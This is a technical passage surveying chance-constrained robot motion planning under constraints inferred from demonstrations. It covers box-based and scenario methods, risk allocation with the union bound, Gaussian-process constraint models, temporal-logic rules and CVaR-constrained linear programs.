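A plan meets the chance constraint exactly when some set of possible constraints has probability at least 1 − ε and the plan satisfies all of them. If such a set exists, the probability of violation is at most ε. Conversely, if a plan meets the chance constraint, the constraints it satisfies form such a set. Planning with a chance constraint is therefore worst-case planning over a set that the planner can choose along with the plan.

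This choice removes much of the excess caution of a credible set fixed in advance. In the earlier example with thirty uncertain edges, trimming every range equally gained less than a centimetre per edge. If only one edge blocks the robot, a planner that chooses its own set can assign the whole 5% to that edge, gain 20 centimetres, and still allow for every position of the other twenty-nine.

Chou and colleagues let the planner choose a fixed number of parameter boxes, B₁ to B_K. Writing F again for the set of constraints that fit the demonstrations, the problem under a uniform belief is:

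minimize c(ξ) over the path ξ and the boxes B₁, …, B_K

subject to: ξ is safe under every θ in every Bₖ, and Σₖ Vol(Bₖ) ≥ (1 − ε) Vol(F)

The boxes must lie inside F and must not overlap, or the planner would count some probability twice. Any solution meets the original chance constraint, but the boxes may be unable to represent a plan with a better objective value.

For example, suppose an obstacle's right and top edges are each equally likely to be anywhere within a range of 1 metre, and a path passes the point 60 centimetres along both ranges. The obstacle contains that point only if both edges extend beyond it, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the path is 84% safe. But the combinations of edge positions that make it safe form an L shape, and a single box inside the L covers at most 60% of the possibilities. If the permitted risk is 20%, the planner would reject the path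 using one box but accept it using two. Using too few boxes can make the planner overestimate a path's risk, but not underestimate it.

The volume condition is hard for solvers to handle because it is not convex. A linear approximation is faster but does not guarantee the exact limit. When looking for the safest plan, Chou and colleagues instead add boxes one at a time and keep the earlier ones fixed, which can miss the best combination.

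### The scenario approach

The scenario approach also turns a chance constraint into a worst case over a set, but it draws that set at random. The plan must satisfy every constraint in the sample.

Suppose the delivery robot has a risk level of 5% and draws 20 hypotheses from its posterior. About 33% of the time, H4 appears and the robot waits for the escort, although route C would have been acceptable. About 12% of the time, neither H3 nor H4 appears, and the robot takes A or B, which have violation probabilities of 30% and 10%. It chooses C in the remaining 55% of cases. Drawing 100 hypotheses almost eliminates the unsafe choices, but the robot waits for the escort 87% of the time. A planner that chooses its own set of hypotheses takes C every time.

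The scenario approach is still useful when the belief is too complicated to integrate, because it needs only samples from it. Its guarantees apply when the plan satisfies every sampled constraint. If those constraints conflict, as they did for the quadrotor with a payload, the method produces no plan.

### Minimizing the risk, or the cost per unit of safety

A designer may not know which risk level a task allows. Chou and colleagues therefore offer two variants that don't require one. The first looks for the smallest ε at which a plan exists, and they use it when the aim is to have as few violations as possible. The other minimizes the ratio

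c(ξ) / P(ξ is safe)

and serves tasks in which the aim is a low expected cost. The planner solves it by guessing a value for the ratio, checking whether any plan achieves it, and adjusting the guess.

These variants can lead to very different choices. Without a deadline, the delivery robot waits for the escort if it minimizes ε, which brings the risk to zero. If it minimizes the ratio, it takes route A, which has a 30% risk of violation but the lowest ratio, at 10/0.70 or about 14.3, compared with 15.6 for B, 25.5 for C and 60 for the escort.

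The ratio makes sense when a violation is only a failed attempt. If each attempt has cost c and succeeds with probability p, independently of earlier attempts, the expected cost until the first success is c/p. This roughly describes a robot that finds a passage blocked and turns around. If the robot breaks something, the ratio does not account for the damage. The ratio also depends on costs that are irrelevant to the choice. If every trip began with 20 minutes of loading, B would have the lowest ratio, although the routes and their risks would be the same.

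### Sampled approximations

The box method needs dynamics and constraints simple enough for a mixed-integer convex solver. For other robots, Chou and colleagues sample a finite set of constraints from the belief and use one of two existing planners. To minimize ε, they apply Hauser's minimum constraint removal to the samples. In a test with a curved constraint described by four parameters, the planner drew 100 samples and found a path that violated one of them.

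Such a count does not guarantee that a path meets the limit. Even a path fixed in advance with a 3% probability of violating the constraints has about a 5% chance of satisfying them in all 100 samples. A planner that compares thousands of paths on the same samples is more likely to find one that satisfies them in every sample only by chance.

A planner for the Blindfolded Traveler's Problem is used to approximate the ratio variant. In this problem, a robot moves through a network of positions and can find out whether a link is blocked only by trying it. The planner uses the samples to estimate the probability that each link is safe, adds a penalty of −β log p(safe) to the link's cost, and searches for the path with the lowest total cost. β controls how strongly the robot avoids risk but does not set a limit on that risk.

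Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which treats the links as if they were blocked independently. If ten links are each 90% safe and the same hypotheses block all of them, the whole path is 90% safe, but the product is 35%. The planner may therefore choose a longer path that is no safer.

### Replanning after a surprise

After each observation it makes while moving, the robot discards the constraint hypotheses that do not fit, plans again with the remaining belief, and switches to the new plan if the old one is no longer safe or best. The observation may be imprecise. If an arm's torque sensor detects contact somewhere on the last few links, for example, the reading shows only that at least one point on those links is in a forbidden place.

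When surprises can occur only at a few places on the path, the robot can compute a tree of plans before it sets off, branching only at the possibly forbidden states. If unexpected obstacles appear, the robot has to update its belief on the way, which took 1.4 seconds for a laser scan of 30,000 points but 30 minutes for a contact with 300 candidate points.

The probability limit applies to each plan under the robot's belief when it makes that plan. It does not limit the risk of the whole sequence of plans, and replanning also raises questions about consistency over time.

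### Three experiments

In the payload test, a quadrotor had to infer six obstacle parameters and a limit on its squared control effort from one demonstration. The demonstration showed that values up to 97.85 were safe, and the true effort limit could be anywhere from there to 100. No plan could satisfy every possible constraint within the time limit, so the planner minimized ε. Its first plan flew over every possible obstacle but exceeded some of the possible effort limits. If the quadrotor detected a violation, it switched to a plan prepared for that case.

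Chou and colleagues compared the belief-based planner with two baselines. The first, their version of the scenario approach, kept adding sampled constraints until no plan could satisfy them all, then used the last plan it had found. The second, an optimistic planner, avoided only the states known to be forbidden, plus a buffer, and replanned after each violation. When the true constraints were drawn from the belief, the belief-based planner averaged 0.54 ± 0.94 violations, the scenario approach 1.30 ± 1.36 and the optimistic planner 9.10 ± 4.65.

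The safest first plan was still quite risky, satisfying only 69.10% of the possible constraints (ε ≈ 0.31). If it failed, the next plan satisfied 54.90% of the constraints still possible, and the three after that satisfied 56.33%, 73.91% and 98.00%. These figures give a 69% chance of no violation, 17% of one and 8% of two, with an average of about 0.53 violations. The measured average was close, at 0.54, and a histogram of 500,000 simulated trials also matched the predicted frequencies.

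This agreement confirms that the planner calculates its risk correctly, but it is not evidence that the belief is correct, because the researchers drew the true constraints from the same belief the planner used. The scenario baseline was also easy to beat, since one awkward early sample could end its search.

The arm experiment was closer to a real surprise because its two demonstrations revealed only part of a shelf. A seven-joint arm had to move from below the shelf to above it. Chou and colleagues used 100 sampled constraints and a network of 5,000 arm positions. The arm reached the goal after 8.19 radians of total joint movement. The same planner without demonstrations, and without the assumption that obstacles are boxes, needed 18.24 radians because it bumped into the shelf several more times. An optimistic planner that removed one blocked link at a time needed 143.31. These results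 illustrate the benefit of the demonstrations, but they come from one task in one environment and do not show how large that benefit usually is. With imperfect demonstrations that people recorded in virtual reality, the arm moved 7.78 radians.

In the third test, a quadrotor crossed a maze with five obstacles of uncertain size and thirty unknown parameters in total. The planner minimized the ratio of control effort to safety probability. Its first plan avoided a likely dead end, climbed over one uncertain obstacle and cut through a region that another obstacle was unlikely to occupy. It also had four alternatives in case that passage was partly or completely blocked. Its average cost was 1.28 ± 0.27. A planner that stayed inside the guaranteed-safe set always took the same long route, at a cost of 6.29, and an optimistic planner averaged 5.51 ± 1.65 because it explored the dead end.

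In this maze, a wrong guess led only to a detour, because the quadrotor could always see obstacles in time to brake. The fivefold saving over worst-case planning might not carry over to constraints that a robot can detect only by violating them.

### What the safety probability assumes

In the arm experiment, the arm hit a box on the lower shelf that was in neither the demonstrations nor the list of hypotheses. The planner had assumed a single box-shaped obstacle, so the true constraint had zero probability under its belief. No choice of ε could have ruled out the collision, because even a plan that satisfied every hypothesis could have gone through the box.

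The collision revealed the error because no single box could explain both the demonstrations and the contact. The method switched to two boxes, which raised the number of parameters from six to twelve, and computed a new belief. The arm then kept further from the shelf and reached the goal. But this check works only after a collision, and only if the collision contradicts every hypothesis. If a slightly larger shelf could have explained the contact, the method would have kept one box and made it larger.

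The stated probability also depends on the prior. In the example with the unknown top edge, a path at 2.8 metres has a 10% risk under the uniform belief, but in a building where every obstacle is 2.9 metres high, that path fails every time. The limit also assumes that the expert was close to locally optimal and that the robot follows the planned path. Even if these assumptions hold, the limit is only an estimate with the sampled planners.

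### Rules about order

Some constraints concern a sequence of actions rather than a region. When setting a table, a robot may have to put down the dinner plate before the bowl that goes on top of it. Shah, Li and Shah (2019) planned with beliefs over such rules in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, a year before the box method appeared. They wrote the rules in linear temporal logic, which can express requirements such as "never do A" and "do not do B until C has happened".

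*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) illustrates the problem with a fork, a bowl and a plate. The robot assigns a probability of 0.3 to one formula and 0.7 to another. The behaviour that best fits both is to place the plate, then the bowl, and leave the fork alone. A robot can often satisfy an improbable rule without violating a more probable one.

When the rules conflict, the robot needs a criterion, and Shah and colleagues propose four:

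- Satisfy the most likely formula.
- Satisfy as many formulas as possible ("maximum coverage").
- Maximize the total probability of the satisfied formulas ("minimum regret").
- Keep the most likely formulas until their total probability reaches 1 − ε, then maximize the satisfied probability among those ("chance constrained").

Despite its name, minimum regret is the same as minimizing the probability of a violation, so it corresponds to the variant of the box method that minimizes ε. Maximum coverage, which counts the formulas satisfied, can give a very different result. In one example, two formulas with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.15 are compatible with each other but not with a third, which has a probability of 0.80. Maximum coverage satisfies the first two, which leaves an 80% probability of a violation.

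The chance-constrained criterion uses a credible set fixed before planning, whereas the box method chooses its set together with the plan. The criterion also rewards the robot for satisfying the kept formulas but does not require it to satisfy all of them. The risk therefore stays below ε only if the kept formulas are compatible and the robot follows them all.

To plan with any of these criteria, the method tracks what each formula still requires and adds this to the robot's state. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can then find a policy. In the main test, a robot had to place eight objects, three of them in a fixed order. After thirty demonstrations, 25 formulas were still possible, and the true one was the fourth most likely. The researchers ran each policy 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation.

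| Criterion | Formulas kept | States needed to track them | Violations on the robot (of 20) | Violations in simulation (of 20,000) | Different orders used in simulation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, ε = 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, ε = 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

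Planning with only the most likely formula failed in half of the simulated runs, because that formula lacked one of the true ordering rules. Keeping three formulas almost eliminated the failures, even though the true formula was not among them. Together, the three evidently imposed nearly the same order as the true formula. This case is favourable because extra ordering rules only reduce the variety of orders the robot can follow, whereas each additional hypothesis makes the delivery robot's trip longer.

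### Later work, to 2026

*Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Wang and Berenson, 2021) replaced the boxes with a smooth probabilistic model. This model needs less prior knowledge of the constraint's shape and lets the planner meet a specified safety probability exactly.

Another way to make a strict limit practical is to reduce the uncertainty first. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) point out in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* that earlier planners allow for uncertainty but do not request demonstrations that would reduce it. Their algorithm draws several possible constraints from the posterior and finds the point on each one's boundary where the model's uncertainty is highest. It then requests a demonstration with a start and goal chosen so that the expert's path is likely to touch the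 true boundary near that point. In tests with a simulated vehicle, a simulated quadrotor and a real arm, this method recovered constraints more accurately than using demonstrations with random starts and goals.

Some recent planners use safety margins around a single estimate instead of a belief. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) infers constraints from video by tracking points on objects, then enlarges the required clearance to allow for errors in perception and in the learned model of motion. In a rope-handling task, the allowance for errors in learning the constraint raised the clearance from 38.0 to 39.3 centimetres, though some of the constants used to calculate the allowance were illustrative. The planner also added a margin for errors during execution. In simulation, a car and an arm each avoided the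 true obstacle in all 1,000 trials, and the rope avoided it in 92 of 100.

Such margins protect against small errors in the chosen constraint, but not against choosing the wrong one. When Qiu and colleagues gave their method three possible sequences of rules for tying a knot, it correctly chose the one that best fitted the optimality conditions, but the errors of the other two were only about 0.7% and 1.2% larger. With differences this small, a planner with a belief over the sequences would probably have kept all three, although these figures are not probabilities.

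"95% safe" can also mean different things in different papers. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) assumes known forbidden areas but unknown robot dynamics. Its probability is an average over planning problems drawn from some distribution, not over hypotheses about one problem. A robot could meet a 5% limit of this kind even if it failed half the time in one building out of ten and never in the others. A limit under a posterior applies to the plan the robot is about to carry out, but it is only as reliable as the posterior.

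## Dividing a permitted risk among constraints and time steps

A chance constraint on a plan limits the probability of any violation between the start and the goal, but many planners check a path one step or one obstacle at a time. If a planner applies a 10% limit for the whole trip to each of 50 steps, and the robot has an independent 10% chance of a violation at each step, the chance of at least one violation is 99.5%. The planner therefore has to divide the permitted risk among the steps. The usual way of dividing it works well for gusts of wind or sensor noise, but can fail badly when the uncertainty is about what is forbidden.

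### The union bound and equal shares

For any two events A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

Adding further events one at a time gives the same result for any number of them. If Vₜ is the event that the robot breaks the constraint at step t, then

P(V₁ or V₂ or … or V_T) ≤ P(V₁) + P(V₂) + … + P(V_T)

By the union bound (also known as Boole's or Bonferroni's inequality), the planner can keep the total risk at or below ε by giving each step a share δₜ and requiring P(Vₜ) ≤ δₜ, where Vₜ is a violation at step t. The shares must add up to at most ε. With ε = 0.10 and 50 equal shares, each step gets 0.002.

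The bound wastes little of the permitted risk when violations are rare and independent. Fifty independent steps, each with a risk of 0.002, have a joint risk of 9.5%, close to the permitted 10%. The waste comes from dividing the risk equally. A robot crossing an open hall has almost no chance of hitting a wall, but equal division still reserves risk for each step in the hall, which leaves less for the narrow doorway at the end. If the robot's position error follows a normal distribution, a share of 0.002 requires a margin of 2.88 standard deviations at the doorway, compared with 1.28 for a share of 0.10.

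In the tests reported in *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020), dividing the risk equally left the true probability of failure far below the permitted 3%, while better-chosen shares brought it close to the limit. Equal shares remain common because they are simple. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) uses them for one part of its risk budget, despite the extra caution, because they add no variables and keep the optimization convex.

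### Iterative risk allocation

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, compare the problem to driving a racing car. A good driver passes close to the wall at a corner, where this shortens the path, and stays further away on the straight, where going closer gains nothing. Their algorithm, iterative risk allocation, moves risk in the same way:

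1. Give every step an equal share.
2. Turn the shares into safety margins and find the best path that respects them.
3. Wherever the path does not touch the margin, lower the share δₜ to αδₜ + (1 − α)rₜ. Here rₜ is the path's actual risk at that step, and α is a number between 0 and 1.
4. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps where the path touches the margin, and plan again.

Suppose a total risk of 0.10 is divided equally among 50 time steps, so each has a share of 0.002. The path touches the margin at 10 steps and has an actual risk of 0.0002 at each of the other 40. With α = 0.3, the shares of those 40 steps fall to 0.00074, which frees about 0.05. Dividing this among the other 10 steps keeps the total at 0.10, raises their shares to about 0.007 and shrinks their margins from 2.88 to 2.46 standard deviations.

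The path never gets worse from one round to the next, because the lowered shares are still above the old path's actual risk, so that path remains allowed. Raising the other shares only adds options. The algorithm may still stop before finding the best division, because it has no unused risk left to move once the path touches the margin at every step. It also needs a starting path that meets every share. When there is none, a variant in *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) gives the unused risk to the steps that exceed their shares.

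Ono and Williams tested iterative risk allocation on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay as close as possible to the floor of Monterey Bay, with at most a 5% chance of hitting it over 20 steps. The vehicle's average planned altitude was 55.2 metres. An older method with a much looser bound kept the vehicle at 99.3 metres, with a failure probability below 0.001%. A method that planned with 20 random samples reached 51.1 metres, but its true failure probability was 8.5%, above the limit. It also took 481 seconds, compared with 4.1 for iterative risk allocation.

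The vehicle's true probability of failure was 3.7%. In *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a second paper from 2008, Ono and Williams found a similar figure, 3.78%, over 237 random problems with the same 5% limit. Some of the remaining gap between these figures and the limit comes from the union bound. A vehicle that has drifted too low at one step is often still too low at the next, and the bound counts both violations.

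### When one wrong hypothesis causes every violation

For inferred constraints, the union bound can greatly overstate risk because it counts the same uncertainty again at every time step. Suppose a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.10 forbids a corridor, and the robot takes 50 steps to go through it. The robot violates the constraint at all 50 steps if the hypothesis is true and at none if it is false, so the joint probability of a violation is 0.10. The union bound adds 0.10 fifty times and gives 5, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. A planner that relied on the bound would reject this path under a 10% limit, even though the path meets that limit.

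Moving risk between steps does not help, because every step has a risk of 0.10 and needs a share at least that large. Dividing the same path into 100 shorter steps would raise the sum to 10. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2022) likewise finds that the union bound can remain too cautious even with the best possible shares.

A planner also cannot assume that violations tend to coincide. Suppose each of 20 steps has a 5% probability of being forbidden. If a single hypothesis forbids all of them, the path has a 5% risk. If 20 mutually exclusive hypotheses, each with a probability of 5%, forbid one different step each, one of them must be true and the robot is certain to break the constraint. The union bound is exact in this second case, while treating the steps as independent would give a risk of only 64%. The step risks are the same in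 both cases, so the planner must also account for which hypotheses they come from.

With a finite list of hypotheses, it can add up probabilities over hypotheses instead of steps:

P(violation) = Σᵢ pᵢ · P(violation at any step, if hᵢ is true)

If the robot follows its path exactly, the last factor is 1 or 0, and each hypothesis counts once however many steps it forbids. If the robot's motion is also uncertain, the planner can use the union bound within each hypothesis. For example, suppose the total limit is 10% and the path uses a corridor that is forbidden under a hypothesis with a probability of 8%. This leaves 2% for accidents under the other hypotheses, which have a combined probability of 92%. If the corridor is allowed, the robot may therefore have a 2.2% chance of drifting into a wall, or about 0.043% at each of 50 steps.

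A planner can also estimate the joint probability from sampled scenarios, as *CC-VPSTO* (2024) does for robots among uncertain obstacles. A scenario with several collisions adds no more to the estimated risk than a scenario with one.

In *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty*, Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez (2017) surround each uncertain obstacle with a "shadow", a region that contains the whole obstacle with probability at least 1 − εᵢ. A robot that stays out of the shadow has at most probability εᵢ of ever hitting that obstacle, however long its path, so they don't have to divide the risk among time steps. They need the union bound only to add the risks from different obstacles.

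Their algorithm also chooses each obstacle's share of the permitted risk. For a given path, it enlarges each obstacle's shadow until it almost touches the path, which gives the smallest εᵢ it can prove for that obstacle. An obstacle far from the path can have a huge shadow, so it uses almost none of the permitted risk. The sum of the εᵢ may still overestimate the collision risk if a single mistake, such as a misaligned map, would put several obstacles in the robot's way at once.

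Control researchers are still looking for alternatives to adding up separate risks. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) sets one limit on the error of the whole trajectory. In the benchmarks of *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (2026), the same random quantities affect every constraint, so the union bound is loose there too.

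### A joint safety probability from a Gaussian process

The planner that Chou and colleagues posted in 2021 and published in 2022 accounts for correlation without a list of hypotheses. It describes the unknown constraint as a function g, where g(x) ≤ 0 means that state x is safe, and represents uncertainty about g with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. Here, the values at nearby points are strongly correlated, so if one state is forbidden, its neighbours probably are too.

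As in their earlier work, Chou and colleagues use the optimality conditions to find the points where the expert touched the edge of the forbidden region (g = 0). One linear program checks each step of a demonstration for such contact, and a second finds the direction in which g increases there. The demonstrations do not determine how steeply g increases, and sometimes they fit several directions. The method keeps only the points where the direction is unique and fits the Gaussian process to them, penalizing functions that would make the demonstrated states unsafe.

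To plan, the method grows a tree of possible motions from the start. Before adding a new state, it considers the full path x₁, …, x_K from the start to that state and computes

P(safe) = P(g(x₁) ≤ 0 and g(x₂) ≤ 0 and … and g(x_K) ≤ 0)

The Gaussian process gives a mean for each of the K values of g and a K-by-K covariance matrix. The planner integrates the resulting normal distribution over the region where all K values are at most zero, and adds the state only if the result is at least 1 − ε. If two states are each 90% safe, the probability that both are safe is 81% when their values of g are independent and 90% when they are perfectly correlated. For positive correlations in between, it lies between 81% and 90%, depending on the covariance.

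The calculation needs no union bound and, apart from numerical error, is exact for the chosen states if the true constraint is a draw from the Gaussian process. It does not check positions between those states.

A similar problem arises when a robot's dynamics are unknown. *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2019) notes that many methods treat successive values of one unknown function as independent, as if uncertainty about a fixed function were new noise at every step.

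### The car, quadrotor and arm studies

The car had to stay below a maximum elevation on hilly terrain, but the method was given neither the map nor the limit. From nine demonstrations, it found most of the points where the expert had driven along the edge of the forbidden area. It also correctly attributed the curve in one path to the car's limited steering rather than to the constraint. The learned map was wrong in the middle of two forbidden areas, where there was little data. With a required safety probability of 0.9, planning took three minutes on average, about half of it spent computing the joint probability. All five plans shown satisfied the true constraint.

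A simulated quadrotor faced two kinds of obstacle. The first was a pair of boxes, whose shape the method learned fairly well from 24 short demonstrations, although the learned obstacle was hollow because no demonstration can enter it. The second was a tree-like shape made of three ellipsoids. After 25 demonstrations, the planner produced six paths around it, all of them safe, in an average of 90 seconds each. In the last study, the method used 50 demonstrations to learn which combinations of joint angles would make a planar arm with three joints hit an obstacle, and planning took about two minutes.

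Chou and colleagues measured the accuracy of the learned constraints by counting the states that each one wrongly classified as safe or unsafe. The Gaussian process classified a state as safe if its mean value of g, plus some number of standard deviations (SD), was at most zero. For comparison, they also fitted a union of boxes and a neural network. The table gives percentages of states and includes a simpler test in which a robot wiped a cup.

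| Constraint | Falsely safe, no margin | Falsely safe, 2.33 SD | Falsely unsafe, no margin | Falsely unsafe, 2.33 SD | Falsely safe, box method | Falsely safe, neural network |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cup | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 4.68 | 22.62 | 52.71 |
| Car | 1.74 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 66.31 | 5.95 | 15.56 |
| Quadrotor, boxes | 3.23 | 0.14 | 1.65 | 87.19 | 0.00 | 10.86 |
| Quadrotor, tree | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 37.77 | 14.87 | 23.43 |
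| Arm | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 73.49 | 17.18 | 15.03 |

The box method did best on the box-shaped obstacles, where it was given the number of boxes, two, in advance. On the other constraints, it wrongly classified many more states as safe than the Gaussian process did. On the tree, it was still inaccurate when the researchers stopped it after two hours.

For the car, a margin of 2.33 standard deviations almost eliminated falsely safe states, but it also wrongly classified two-thirds of the states as unsafe. Most of this caution came from the first standard deviation, which raised the falsely unsafe share from 0.42% to 58.76% and cut the falsely safe share from 1.74% to 0.32%. The Gaussian process is uncertain wherever it has no nearby data, so even a moderate margin rules out most places far from the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues say this can be desirable, because those places may contain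 constraints that the demonstrations never revealed, but they acknowledge that it may restrict the robot needlessly.

The table applies a margin to each state separately, while the planner tests whole paths, so these percentages do not describe the planner's own behaviour. A margin of 2.33 standard deviations requires each state to be at least 99% safe. A path that meets a joint limit of 90% could still pass through a state that is less than 99% safe. Conversely, a path through 50 states that are each exactly 99% safe would be only about 61% safe if their values were independent, so it would fail the joint test.

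The studies also provide little evidence that paths rated 90% safe are actually safe 90% of the time. All the car's plans face the same true constraint, so a single error in the learned map could make several fail together. Five successes on one map are therefore weaker evidence than five successes on different maps.

### Constraints of unequal severity

Iterative risk allocation moves risk to wherever it improves the objective most, even if a violation there would be much worse than elsewhere. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, prevent this by setting separate limits for different groups of requirements. In their example, a small passenger aircraft must visit a scenic area and land at its destination while avoiding a storm and no-fly zones. The probability of missing one of the goals must be below 1%, and the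 probability of entering a storm or no-fly zone must be at most 0.0001%. The planner can move risk between requirements that share a limit, but not from the goals to the storm. With a single limit of 1%, it could allow a 0.9% probability of entering the storm, 9,000 times the separate limit.

Suppose the designer permits the delivery robot a 30% chance of any violation but only a 1% chance of a cost of 10 or more. The 30% limit alone would let the robot take route A. But routes A and C each have a 2% chance of a cost of 10 or more, so under both limits the robot takes B.

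Very small risk limits are hard to apply to inferred constraints. A limit of 0.0001% requires the robot to satisfy every relevant hypothesis whose probability exceeds one in a million. A few demonstrations rarely provide enough data to distinguish probabilities this small, and with 20 equally weighted samples the smallest possible risk above zero is 5%. In practice, the robot has to avoid the severe violation under every hypothesis it considers, and the designer can choose how much risk to accept only for milder violations.

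A designer could instead weight each violation by its severity and limit the expected total, as in a constrained MDP. This needs no union bound, because expected values add exactly even when violations are correlated. However, a plan can stay within the limit and still carry a small chance of disaster.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* that planners usually minimize the average cost of all runs, including failed ones, so failing can lower the cost. A quadcopter that crashes early uses little battery, so even under a strict limit on severe failures, the planner may use its permitted risk to crash on purpose. Their method removes this incentive by minimizing the expected cost of the safe runs only.

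## Limiting the tail of constraint cost under a posterior, from 2022

A limit on CVaR accounts for the severity of violations and does not require the planner to divide the permitted risk among time steps. The planner adds up a plan's cost over the whole trip under each hypothesis, then averages the worst cases. This requires a posterior over cost functions. Researchers could infer such posteriors by 2022, but the best-known methods reduced them to a single constraint before choosing a policy.

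### Reducing a posterior to one constraint

In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) infer a posterior over sets of forbidden states. They report that their policies are safer than those from earlier methods and attribute this to more accurate constraints. In their abstract, they describe planning with the whole posterior only as an "opportunity". According to Liu and colleagues, the method provides two estimates, the most probable constraint set and the posterior average.

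The most probable set may still have a very low probability. Suppose each of ten cells independently has a 40% probability of being forbidden. The most probable set forbids none of them, but its probability is only 0.6%, and a path through all ten cells would almost certainly break the constraint. The average keeps the 40% for each cell but loses the information about which cells are forbidden together. In 2024, Papadimitriou and Brown still wrote that the posterior "could be used" to design policies that meet safety criteria.

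*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended the Bayesian approach to continuous states with a neural network. For each state-action pair, the network outputs a Beta distribution, over values between 0 and 1, for how permissible the action is. These separate distributions don't show whether the same mistake would affect many pairs. In the earlier example, a single hypothesis with a probability of 10% forbids the whole 50-step corridor. At a cost of 1 per step, the average cost in the worst 10% of cases is 50, but a planner that drew each step's cost independently would estimate it at about 9.

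*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), comes closer to a risk limit. The user states a confidence level, and the method returns a constraint meant to be at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. It uses a low quantile of the Beta distribution for a path's feasibility. For example, a Beta distribution with parameters 8 and 2 has a mean of 0.80 and a 5th percentile of about 0.57, so a user who asks for 95% confidence gets 0.57. With more evidence, represented by parameters of 80 and 20, the 5th percentile rises to about 0.73. This also lets the user see when they have enough demonstrations. Like value-at-risk, a quantile doesn't measure how bad the cases beyond it are.

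### The CVaR-constrained program

A planner can keep the whole list of hypotheses and limit the CVaR of their costs. Let hypothesis i have probability pᵢ and cost function cᵢ, and let u(s, a) again be a policy's discounted visit counts. The policy's expected cost under hypothesis i is

Cᵢ = Σ u(s, a) cᵢ(s, a)

By Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the CVaR of these costs is at most d exactly when some threshold σ satisfies

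σ + (1/q) Σᵢ pᵢ(Cᵢ − σ)₊ ≤ d

The planner can therefore choose σ along with the policy. As in BROIL's linear program, an extra variable zᵢ replaces each excess (Cᵢ − σ)₊. The full program is:

maximize Σ u(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to

σ + (1/q) Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ ≤ d

zᵢ ≥ Σ u(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) − σ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) for every state s, and u ≥ 0

Once the planner has sampled the hypotheses, every cᵢ(s, a) is a fixed number, so the program is linear in u, σ and z. Each additional hypothesis adds one variable and one condition besides zᵢ ≥ 0. With 1,000 hypotheses, a grid of 3,600 cells with four moves per cell gives 14,400 visit counts and 1,001 other variables, which a standard solver can manage. Unlike BROIL, the program puts the tail in a constraint, so it rules out any policy with a CVaR above d, however high the reward.

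The linear program can also mix routes. With q = 0.10 and a CVaR budget of 3.2, a delivery robot that must choose a single route takes B, which needs 14 minutes. In the linear program's solution, the robot takes A on a third of its trips and B on the rest, for an average of 12.7 minutes. The mixture's average constraint cost is 2.67 under H3 and 5.33 under H4. The worst 10% of the posterior consists of exactly these two hypotheses, so the CVaR is 0.8 × 2.67 + 0.2 × 5.33, or 3.2.

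However, the 5.33 is an average over trips. If H4 is true, a trip costs 10 when the robot takes A and 3 when it takes B. The program limits the expected cost under bad hypotheses, but not how much the cost varies from trip to trip.

### Training on sampled hypotheses

Large or continuous problems need a policy gradient instead of a linear program, and one follows from the same formula. The algorithm attaches a price κ to the constraint and improves

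expected return − κ (CVaR − d)

For the current policy, it estimates every Cᵢ by scoring the same recorded trajectories with each cost function, as PG-BROIL does with rewards. It then sorts the costs and finds the threshold σ*. The gradient of the CVaR is a weighted sum, Σᵢ wᵢ∇Cᵢ. A hypothesis has weight wᵢ = pᵢ/q if its cost is above σ* and zero if its cost is below. Hypotheses exactly at σ* share the remaining weight, so that the weights sum to 1.

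Route A at q = 0.05 shows why the remainder matters. H4, with a cost of 10, has a weight of 0.02/0.05 = 0.4. H2 and H3 both have a cost of 2, the threshold, so they share the remaining 0.6. If the algorithm counted them fully as part of the tail, their combined weight would be 5.6, and it would greatly overemphasize reducing the cost under them. With thousands of equally probable samples, the difference is small.

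Each action's weight in the policy update is then

Aʳ(s, a) − κ Σᵢ wᵢAᵢ(s, a)

Here Aʳ is the action's advantage in reward, and Aᵢ is how much more the action costs than the policy's average behaviour under hypothesis i. After each round, the algorithm raises κ if the CVaR is above d and lowers it if below. It may stop at a policy that is only locally best, and the hypotheses in the tail can change abruptly between updates, as they did in PG-BROIL.

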